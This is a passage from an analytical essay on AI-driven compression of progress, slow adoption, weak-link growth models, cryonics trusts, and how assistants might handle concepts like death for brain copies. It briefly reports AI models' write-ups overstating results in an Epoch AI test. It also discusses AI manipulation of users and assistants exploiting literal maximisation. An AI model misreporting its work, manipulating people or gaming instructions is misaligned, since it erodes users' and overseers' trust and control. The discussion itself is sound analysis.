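This record is better evidence that products are slow to develop than that people are slow to adopt them. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but San Antonio had no driverless service until 2026, so the law wasn't what held the service back for most of that time. Once the cars worked well enough, Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in about two years. If AI researchers could shorten the long wait for a working product, self-driving cars would be a poor guide to how long development and adoption take together. Narayanan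 would presumably reply that they couldn't shorten it much, because the cars would still have to drive the miles needed to get them working.

### How fast people and firms were adopting AI in 2026

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on what surveys count. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Because big firms use AI more, the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that this weighting raised the share from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26.

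Firms have adopted AI quickly, but daily use at work has barely grown. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work by that November. The figures for firms can't be compared directly with those for 2026, because the Census Bureau then changed its question from whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Daily use at work rose only from 12.1% of working-age adults in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*.

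Narayanan's slides similarly show that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. From this he calculates that labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes people about a quarter more productive while they use it.

Firms also seem to buy AI much faster than they reorganise around it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are probably keener on new tools than most. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a broader survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these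 firms, 69% used some form of AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

American productivity statistics are consistent with both views. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, which is volatile. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), discussing the second-quarter figures, listed early effects of AI among the possible reasons why businesses were producing more in roughly the same hours. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and growth over the latest year was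 no higher than the average since late 2019, so AI has not yet visibly changed the trend.

Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is little evidence against the compression argument. A century of progress in a decade would require technology to improve by about 15% a year, but the argument implies that rate only after research parity, so both sides should have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. The surveys are more useful because they show that firms buy AI long before they adapt to it, much as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

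### Four moments at which a question can reach an assistant

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right, and brain copying comes into wide use forty years after the first working copy, an assistant might have to decide what "die" means long before then. Their argument about speed concerns economic effects, as they make clear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An invention needs millions of users to change an economy, but only one to make an instruction unclear.

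A question about an invention can reach an assistant at four moments:

1. A person plans ahead. A user who has read about brain copying asks for a will that covers a future copy. The invention need not exist yet.
2. Researchers seek approval. A laboratory asks its assistant to draft an application to an ethics board, and the draft has to describe switching off a test copy either as the end of an experiment or as the death of a participant.
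3. Somebody uses the invention for the first time. That person's assistant has to decide who owns the house.
4. Many people use it. Ordinary assistants now find copies among their users' relatives, employers and customers.

Slow diffusion delays only mass use. The first use of an invention requires a working version and one person willing to try it. Researchers normally seek approval before that first use, and people can start planning as soon as they believe the invention is coming.

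Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a reason why questions about a new technology might now arise sooner than they used to. In the 1990s, people who heard about the internet could put off thinking about it because a computer cost too much, and by the time they bought one they had practised at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so anyone who hears of one has to decide whether to use it, even if most people decide not to. Brain copying would need a clinic, so it would take longer to become available, but news of it would still spread overnight. A user who asked "Should I have myself copied before the operation?" would need advice on what copying could do for "myself", even if the answer turned out to be no.

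A planning question is easier than the others in that the assistant can still ask the user what should happen to the house. Being able to ask makes an early question less dangerous, but it doesn't make such questions come up any later.

### What cryonics contracts already have to settle

Cryonics is the storage of a legally dead person's body or brain at very low temperature, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. It has spread very slowly since the first person was stored in 1967. By 2026 Alcor, an Arizona organisation and one of the largest providers, reported just over 260 preserved patients, and nobody anywhere had revived a preserved person, according to EBSCO. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) reported that about 500 people had been frozen and, by one estimate, about 5,500 more planned to be.

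These few thousand people have already had to deal with the meaning of "dead" in documents they signed. Alcor's published contract terms apply to people "who have been declared legally dead". That status is useful because life insurance pays out on death, and many members rely on it to cover the cost. It also means that the American law on anatomical gifts applies, under which people can leave their bodies to a medical school. Cryonics Archive's *The Legal Status of Cryonics Patients* explains that members use the same law to leave their bodies to Alcor, which largely prevents relatives from burying or cremating them.

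Many of the same people don't believe that they will really be dead. They hold that death may be reversible while the brain still contains enough information for some future technology to restore the person. Cryonics Archive acknowledges that this "information-theoretic" definition has no legal validity. Its *Matters of Life and Death* reasonably argues in the definition's defense that if every unconscious person with an uncertain prognosis counted as dead, intensive care units would regularly be treating the dead. The insurer therefore pays only if a member is dead, but there is no point in saving the money unless that death can be reversed.

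Lawyers have created the revival trust to address the second half of this problem. A trustee holds a frozen client's money until the client comes back. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* describes a model document that Alcor wrote for members to take to lawyers, because most lawyers used to refuse such work or charge heavily for it. Drafting a revival trust costs perhaps $5,000 to $15,000, according to Next Avenue.

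The lawyers who write these trusts disagree about whether the revived person is legally the same person as the client, which is an example of concept breakdown in legal practice. Mark House, who works with Alcor, treats them as different people, partly because a person can't be the beneficiary of their own trust. Peggy Hoyt, an estate planner in Florida, treats them as the same person. House therefore names only the revived person as beneficiary, while Hoyt often arranges for relatives or the cryonics facility to receive money in the meantime, so that the trust always has a living or active beneficiary.

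Both keep the trust going without settling the philosophical question. House appoints a trust protector, a person or body with the power to decide whether revival has happened, and has worked with Alcor on committees whose members would be replaced over the centuries. Hoyt makes clients write down their own definition of revival. Some count it only if they return as the same person with all their memories. Others would accept a clone, and others don't mind having no body if their brain is running on a computer, which answers the question about the copied user for the purposes of their own money.

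Greenleaf Trust (2024), a trust company, raises other open questions, such as what should happen if somebody revives the client too early or a disaster destroys the body. If the trustees gave up after a thousand years, the money might have to go to thousands of descendants, each with a claim to a tiny share.

An assistant could easily take on part of this work, but it would have to handle cases like that of a man who joined Alcor in 1985. He put the same several pages about his preservation into his trust and every version of his will. A doctor pronounced him dead on October 10, 2004, and the trust's attorney telephoned Alcor the next morning, according to an Alcor case report. An assistant managing his papers would have needed to know that someone had to call Alcor in Arizona before anyone called an undertaker, because cremation would have ended whatever chance he had of revival.

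### Few users, bans and permissive places

The critics' best reply is that such cases are rare. About 5,500 people plan to be frozen, fewer than one in a million of the world's eight billion. An assistant with a billion users, drawn evenly from the world's population, would serve around 700 of them, most of whom would have lawyers and written definitions. In 2009 Levenberg told a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons" that the legal problem of revival trusts would become increasingly common over the next ten to fifteen years. Fifteen years later, House estimated that he had worked with about 100 people planning to be frozen. Cryonics therefore supports the claim that assistants will face concept breakdown early, but not the claim that they will face it often.

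The number of people who sign up for cryonics may understate how many would plan for something that worked. Cryonics costs from $28,000 to $200,000 and has never revived anyone. A clinic that had produced one talking copy would have much better evidence, and each client's plans would also involve a spouse, an employer and a bank. But this is a guess about demand, and even a hundredfold rise would leave fewer than one person in ten thousand making such plans.

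Critics can add that regulators may forbid first use. Regulators could ban brain copying without deciding whether a copy is a person, just as the California officials who closed the freeways to Waymo didn't have to decide whether software can be a driver. A ban would postpone the first use and everything after it. People could still plan, however, and a ban would be harder to enforce against inventions that need no clinic, such as software that imitates a real person.

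A ban also has to hold everywhere to stop an invention, because companies can start using it in any one place that allows it. Kara Kockelman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, says Waymo and Tesla started in Austin because Texas has permissive rules and the city likes new technology. She adds in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) that once the companies were operating under those rules, it made sense to spread to the state's other big cities.

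American states have competed over trusts in much the same way. Many limit the life of a trust to 90 or 100 years, which is too short for a client who may need one for several centuries. Some states have relaxed or repealed the limit to attract trust business. Arizona now allows 500 years and Florida 1,000. George Bearup, an adviser at Greenleaf Trust, thinks these laws led some people to consider preserving their bodies by making them wonder what they would do with a thousand-year trust.

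Strict regulators can sometimes influence what companies do elsewhere, though. *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after California's order, Waymo voluntarily stopped using freeways in every American market, including Texas. A company with a large business in California has reasons to respect the state's regulators that a small copying clinic abroad would not have. Permissive places can also tighten their rules. In 2026, Texas began requiring companies to register their driverless vehicles and agree on emergency plans with local law enforcement.

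Permissive jurisdictions therefore weaken the argument from bans much more than the argument from small numbers. A few determined people would travel, as patients do for treatments they can't get at home. But they and their copies would come back to the same houses, marriages and bank accounts. If the copied user's heart stopped at home, the wife would bring her claim to a local court, and a law against copying people would not by itself settle who owned the house.

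## The case that research itself would be held back by its slowest steps

Most of the obstacles on Narayanan's list lie outside the laboratory. Some economists expect delays inside it too, because a discovery takes many steps and AI may speed up only some of them. A team that wants to copy a brain has to design a scanner, build it, scan tissue and check that the model behaves like the original. Even if AI finishes the design in an afternoon, the team still has to complete the other steps.

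The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from medicine. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and the others still need a person.

### Why unlimited software would make a country only 2% richer

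Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a formula for the output Y of a whole economy:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the exponent on each Yᵢ is negative, so the sum depends mostly on the scarce tasks, and a task done in very large quantities adds almost nothing to it.

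The formula is simplest at σ = ½, where it becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Suppose there are two tasks and the economy does 2 units of each, so Y is 1. If machines raise the first task to a million units, Y rises to just under 2, and it cannot pass 2 unless someone does more of the second task.

Now suppose that machines can do some group of tasks in unlimited amounts, and that this group accounts for a share s of all spending. In a competitive economy, a group's share of spending equals its share of the sum in the formula. Unlimited output removes that part of the sum and leaves 1 − s. Applying the outer exponent shows that total output grows by a factor of

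(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = ½, an unlimited free supply of something that makes up a share s of the economy multiplies output by exactly 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is under 1%. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

The same formula gives surprisingly small gains for much broader automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19%, although with σ = ¾ output would more than triple. The 19% is the gain if the accountants and programmers whom machines replace do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the model would be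 about 48%.

There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks substituted easily for one another, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computers as computing became cheap. Jones and Tonetti also cite a survey of published estimates that puts the elasticity between machines and labour at about 0.3. Other recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ should be lower than any of these figures.

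The past also suggests that machines raise productivity more by taking over new tasks than by getting better at old ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then model a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and the new ideas allow more automation. Their March 2026 version simulates two futures.

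| | AI continues the past pattern | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement at a task | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

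The equations no longer describe a possible world once they give infinite income, but they do imply that growth becomes extremely fast before that point. In the slower future, the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them. The two paths separate only when the remaining human tasks start to run out.

The faster future allows for more compression than the paper's reputation suggests. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In this scenario, growth would be nearly 10% in the early 2040s even with weak links in place, so each year would bring about five years of ordinary growth. In a later run of the same scenario, shown in Jones's slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13%. However, the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual rate, so its timeline is already ahead of the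 real economy.

### How much depends on the speed of automation

The most common reply is that Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because they assume slow automation. Their revisions to *Past Automation and Future AI* support this reply. In the version they presented in February 2026, weak links delayed explosive growth by 75 years, according to a summary by Balsinde (2026). The faster scenario in the March version has the same σ and the same kind of weak links, but machines improve faster and take over tasks sooner, and growth explodes within 40 years of the starting date.

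An approximation in the paper shows why. Growth tends to explode if a quantity called Φ is above 1, where

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in how well people do a task, the 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, and x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1 when x is 1.7% and about 2 when x is 4%.

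The blog Bayesian Investor attributes most of the slow growth to the low elasticity. In the formula, either the elasticity or the speed of automation could be responsible, but σ would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.7 to have the same effect as the faster automation. A σ of 0.7 is at the very top of the published estimates, so the speed of automation seems the weaker assumption.

It is also harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people in the business sector falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Their data also end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents did much work.

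Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply instead of human labour. This is more a forecast about robots than an objection to the model, and someone who accepted the forecast could put it into the model and get fast growth.

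Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real researchers would aim at the bottlenecks, because whoever removes one can earn a fortune. This objection matters more for particular inventions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a less reassuring result from another model of weak links, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

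Slow economic growth would also be compatible with concepts breaking down early. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that electric light, antibiotics, aeroplanes and the internet all arrived without changing America's 2% growth rate. The ventilator didn't change it either, yet it forced doctors to rethink what counts as death. The article suggests that AI-based research might give the average living person several more decades of healthy life while total growth stays modest. Rapid growth requires machines to take over nearly all the weak links in the economy, whereas a laboratory that wants to copy a brain only has to deal with the weak links in its own project.

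### The slowest steps in a single invention

Suppose an invention needs 35 years of thinking and 15 years of experiments, and each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. At the old pace it takes 50 years. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the experiments twice as fast, the thinking takes about four months and the experiments take seven and a half years. The invention then arrives after about 8 years, and experiments take up more than 95% of that time. Making the thinking a million times faster, instead of 100 times, would save only about four more months.

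If AI speeds up part of a process without limit and leaves the rest alone, the whole process can speed up by at most one divided by the rest's share of the original time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here the experiments take 15 of the original 50 years, or 30%. If they stayed at their old speed, the limit would be 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the invention would still take at least 15 years. Amdahl's law is the same rule as Jones and Tonetti's 1/(1−s) at σ = ½, with shares of time in place of shares of spending.

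The outcome depends heavily on how much experimenting an invention needs.

| Thinking and experiments at the old pace | Thinking 100 times faster, experiments at the old speed | Thinking 100 times faster, experiments twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years and none | 6 months | 6 months |
| 45 years and 5 years | 5.5 years | 3 years |
| 35 years and 15 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| 20 years and 30 years | 30 years | 15 years |

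If experiments ran twice as fast, an invention that would otherwise take 50 years would still arrive within a decade, provided it needed no more than about 19 years of experiments at the old speed. Weak links therefore don't rule out compression, but they make it more important to speed up experiments. If experiments take 30% of the time, they must run at least three times as fast for the whole process to run ten times as fast, however capable the AI is.

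*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives physical inputs a weight of 30%, but it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which is equivalent to setting σ at 1. Thinking 100 times faster and running experiments twice as fast would then speed up the example about 31-fold, and the invention would arrive in under two years instead of eight. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about which value of σ to use.

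Neither extreme seems right for every experiment. Better thinking can sometimes replace a laboratory test with a simulation, or show that a planned test would be uninformative. If AI could eliminate half of the experiments in the example, the invention would take about four years. But a scientist who needs to know whether an implant still works after five years has to wait five years, unless someone discovers an early sign that reliably predicts the answer. The example also treats thinking and experimenting as separate stages, although scientists think while their experiments run. If ten years of the thinking overlapped with the experiments, the invention would take 40 years without AI, so AI would save less time.

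Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies weak links to a laboratory that can move its budget between tasks. He assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of its spending, and uses the equivalent of σ = ½. His formulas give these upper limits for an AI that is infinitely good at whatever it does:

| What the AI does infinitely well | Largest possible speed-up |
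|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44-fold |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2.25-fold |
| Those and a quarter of the human tasks | 4-fold |
| Those and half of the human tasks | 9-fold |
| Those and nine tenths of the human tasks | 225-fold |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. Beyond that point, the machine productivity required falls quickly. If AI does 80% of the human tasks, its machines need to be only about ten times as productive as today's.

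The last figure in the table is so high because the laboratory puts the money it saves into its remaining tasks. Otherwise, the limit would be 15-fold instead of 225-fold. The extra money helps if the remaining task is building more microscopes, but it doesn't help much if experiments have to follow one another, since a second laboratory can't start the next experiment until the previous one has finished. The timing example is the better guide for inventions that depend on such experiments.

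Benjamin Jones bases his choice of σ partly on a study of research teams in hundreds of fields, which found strong bottlenecks in all of them. That study measured how the best and worst members of a team affect its results, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. He also gives an example from his own work, where inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Progress in understanding economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

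### A century of progress with little biology in it

The century of progress in a decade is an average, and some fields would speed up far more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts computational biology among the fast fields and high-energy particle physics among the slow ones. If half of all research sped up 19-fold for ten years and the other half kept its old pace, the simple average would be a tenfold speedup. That is a century of progress in a decade, even though the slow half would have made only ten years of progress.

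This composition problem is mildest for software that imitates a person and worst for life extension, because researchers have to test treatments on people. Copying a mind falls in between, because a team can write a brain simulator on a computer but has to scan real brains to get the data for it. In the running example, an assistant might face software that imitates its user long before it has to decide whether a copy of the user's brain inherits the house.

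Weak links partly answer the composition problem. The growth model measures technology by what an economy can produce. If mathematics and software raced ahead alone, their products would become cheap, people would spend a smaller share of their income on them, and further progress in them would add less and less to the total. By that measure, a century's progress would have to include the slow fields rather than come mostly from software, so it would be harder to achieve in a decade. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, with slow steps holding back each field and slow fields holding back the economy.

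Some parts of biology may move faster, too. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, distinguish data-rich biology from parts of physics where surprising observations are rare, and they expect AI to help more where data are plentiful. They also find today's tools better at design than at coming up with questions. This gives some hope for fields that already have plenty of measurements, but less for a first attempt to scan a whole human brain, because nobody has the data yet.

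### What AI had done for research by late 2026

AI's clearest successes came in mathematics, where the work is almost entirely thinking. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which the mathematician Terence Tao noted anyone could verify extremely quickly. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These results make it more plausible that AI could shrink 35 years of thinking to a few months. They aren't evidence that it could shorten the 15 years of experiments, because proofs don't require experiments.

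People can become the slow step even in a field without laboratories. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

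Narayanan and Kapoor had raised the general worry in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, whose subtitle refers to a "production-progress paradox". More papers need not mean faster progress, and they could slow it if experts spend their time sorting good papers from bad. STOC's numbers show that production rose, but not how many of the extra papers were any good. A plausible paper can also avoid the kind of test that a physical invention has to pass, such as whether a scanner produces a usable image.

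AI research is the next most favourable case, because its experiments run on computers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

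Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

These two studies support the sceptics about timing, though only partly because of slow experiments. In Epoch AI's test, the models could run experiments but still didn't find a good enough idea. Their thinking was itself a limitation, which suggests that AI had not yet reached research parity. Better models could remove that limitation even if laboratories got no faster. The studies tested only one method and two research questions, so neither shows how soon that might happen.

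Figures from Anthropic are better evidence of slow steps. Its staff said AI made them about twelve times as productive while overall progress sped up about 1.7-fold. Under Amdahl's law, those numbers would mean that AI had left about 55% of the research process unaccelerated, and that even infinitely productive staff could not have made progress more than 1.8 times as fast. If the staff overestimated and were really three times as productive, the limit rises to about 2.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power for experiments and for training, and data as candidates for the slow part. The limit isn't permanent, because companies can buy more chips and automate more of the work.

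Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 40 hours a week and puts the saved time back into research, that is a gain of about a fifth. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

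That is what one would expect if experiments were becoming the slowest step. But a growing backlog could also mean that AI suggests many hypotheses that aren't worth testing, in which case little is lost by leaving them untested. The quarter whose backlog shrank also suggests that testing isn't falling behind everywhere. The survey measured only hours and backlogs, so it can't show whether any physical technology arrived sooner.

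Benjamin Jones cites AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case where AI solved a hard step in biology. A drug developer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a compound that acts on it and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Jones judges that the enormous gain at one step has not made drug design as a whole much faster.

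## The case that early arrival would do limited harm

Slow experiments could delay brain copying for years. They would delay software that imitates a person less, and a user can already ask for a will that covers a future copy. Some writers on AI safety accept that such cases may come early but still expect assistants to handle them. They think most mistakes about concepts do little harm, and an assistant in doubt can usually ask somebody.

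### How long a subjective century lasts

In an online exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, worried that AI would speed up progress in technology much more than progress in philosophy. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, replied that the total harm from philosophical error would probably be modest "over the next subjective century". He called this view tentative. He was much more confident that researchers should treat the control of AI as a separate problem, which they can work on without waiting for philosophers.

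Christiano argued that if assistants accept correction, people can keep revising what "death" means long after the assistants arrive. He disagreed with researchers who had argued that people must answer many philosophical questions before they build advanced AI, because they would have to lock in the answers at that point.

How reassuring his estimate is depends on how the century is measured. "Subjective" suggests a century as experienced by whoever is doing the thinking, and a mind that runs ten times as fast as a human one would experience that century in ten calendar years. Compression would fit a century's worth of inventions into about the same period. All of the modest harm would then fall within one decade, and the estimate wouldn't cover the years after it.

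People also take time to correct their mistakes, and faster invention doesn't by itself shorten that time. Suppose a legislature wrongly classes brain copies as property and takes twenty years to repeal the law. If AI compressed a century's worth of inventions into less than those twenty years, the mistake would last through all of them instead of twenty years' worth. The harm would stay modest only if the thinking that corrects such mistakes sped up too, and most of that extra thinking would have to come from AI. Christiano's estimate therefore depends on another of his tentative beliefs, that Dai overestimates how unevenly AI would speed things up.

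### Why many mistakes would be cheap

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith illustrates the idea that less is at stake in marginal cases. He imagines someone who values life and encounters a self-replicating pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a computer updates by simple rules. There may be no answer to whether the pattern is alive, in which case there is less reason to care how an assistant classifies it. Even if the pattern does count as alive, the features that made it a doubtful case probably also mean that it lacks much of what people value about living things.

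The argument that stakes shrink when a doubtful case lacks what people cared about in the clear ones fits the copied user badly. The copy is a doubtful case because it has no body, but it has the memories and character for which people value one another. The wife's home also depends on how the copy is classified, and the house is worth the same to her whatever philosophers conclude.

Carlsmith also argues that an AI's concepts only have to be accurate enough to withstand the pressure that a particular system actually puts on them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that nobody could deliberately build even a machine that maximised paperclips, because it would seek out borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and people did not. Making the machine ask people wouldn't help, since "ask", "us" and "say yes" have borderline cases too. But on Carlsmith's view, an assistant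 that tries to be honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, has little reason to look for strange cases.

The user in the running example did ask for a maximum, "as long as you can". Suppose the estate is $600,000, and the copy costs $50,000 a year to run at full speed and proportionally less at lower speeds. The money lasts 12 years at full speed and 1,200 years at a hundredth of that speed, but the copy experiences 12 years either way. An assistant that maximised calendar years would slow the copy down, which is not what the user meant. If the user had forbidden that, the assistant might pause the copy every night instead. Carlsmith grants that systems can behave like this, moving to the nearest option that a rule fails to block. An assistant that understood the sentence the way a friend would, as a request for good care, would neither slow the copy nor pause it.

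People can usually carry on even when they get a philosophical question wrong. Carlsmith's examples range from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. He is alarmed only by mistakes that lead civilisation permanently down the wrong path. He adds that it takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are wrong.

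By that standard, an assistant could give the house to the wrong party without doing serious harm. Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, set a similar standard in his replies to Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He granted that "end users could certainly hurt themselves", but expected broader governance to stop them from significantly harming everyone else. Both arguments are about harm to civilisation, so they are much less reassuring for an individual user or widow whose assistant makes the mistake.

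### When asking is part of the problem

Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated people, and that philosophers don't understand well where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. A highly capable AI would also predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent can predict and control a child's, so even a well-meaning AI would constantly face cases outside human experience.

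Such an AI often couldn't get help by asking. The case might be too complicated for a person to understand, or there might be no time. Worse, the AI might foresee that different descriptions of the case would get opposite answers. By choosing a description, it would then be deciding the question it wanted advice about.

A much simpler assistant could face this problem before the user has the copy made. It might ask, "If your body dies, should the copy of you lose its home?" It might also ask, "If your body dies, should a program keep your wife out of her house?" A user could easily say no to both. Asking both questions together would at least expose the conflict, though their order might still affect the reply.

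Carlsmith expects similar trouble with honesty, and with policy decisions that later generations couldn't easily reverse, such as early rules for settling space. He would postpone some of the most delicate questions until better AI systems can help with them. People can't postpone the question of manipulation, because the systems they use to work on the other questions will already be in a position to manipulate them.

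Dai thinks better wording would not fix the problem with asking users. Machine-learning systems often fail on cases unlike those they trained on, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI on the user's side could put people in new situations faster than their moral views can develop, so the user might have no settled view for the assistant to discover. Someone who has only read about brain copies might call them programs, then call them people after talking to a friend's copy for a month. That month could have taught the user something or merely worn down an objection, and the assistant would need a theory of good reflection to tell which.

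In the 2019 discussion, Dai added that an AI in a fast-moving world might have to ask its user many such questions, and that the questions could corrupt the user's values. Shah replied that they would presumably do the same damage if the user thought of them on their own. The AI could also hold back the risky questions until it and the user had worked out which ones distort people's values.

Shah's answer is good for a user who is planning ahead. It is less useful once the heart has stopped, because the copy costs money every day and the wife may need the house. The theory could also take a long time. Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and that this may take at least several decades.

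The number of questions seems less of a problem. If a person would have faced twenty such questions over a century at the old pace, compressing that century into a decade would raise two a year, and most people could find time for that. But they would have less time between questions to get used to their last answer and find out whether they still agreed with it.

### Whether philosophy could keep up

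An assistant could rely less on a hurried user if it could work out how people would extend a concept after careful thought. Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to reason in ways people would endorse from the disposition to do so. He expects the ability to come more or less by default with very advanced AI, since a superintelligence would understand human philosophy better than humans do. The ability might still come too late for the earlier systems that assistants run on.

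The disposition worries him more, partly because philosophical answers are hard to grade. A company can train a forecasting system on short-range predictions and see which come true, but a change in philosophers' opinion about personal identity doesn't show that the new opinion is right. If developers reward the answers that graders find convincing, they may get an assistant that can predict how its user would reason but argues persuasively for a different conclusion.

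Dai and Shah disagreed about whether AI would make this problem worse. Shah pointed out that technology could advance faster than philosophy even without AI, so what matters is whether AI would make the gap grow faster. He suspected it might not, because humans are good at technology and only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them in philosophy. Models can also learn from the great deal of philosophical writing on the internet, while technologies require experiments that yield little data.

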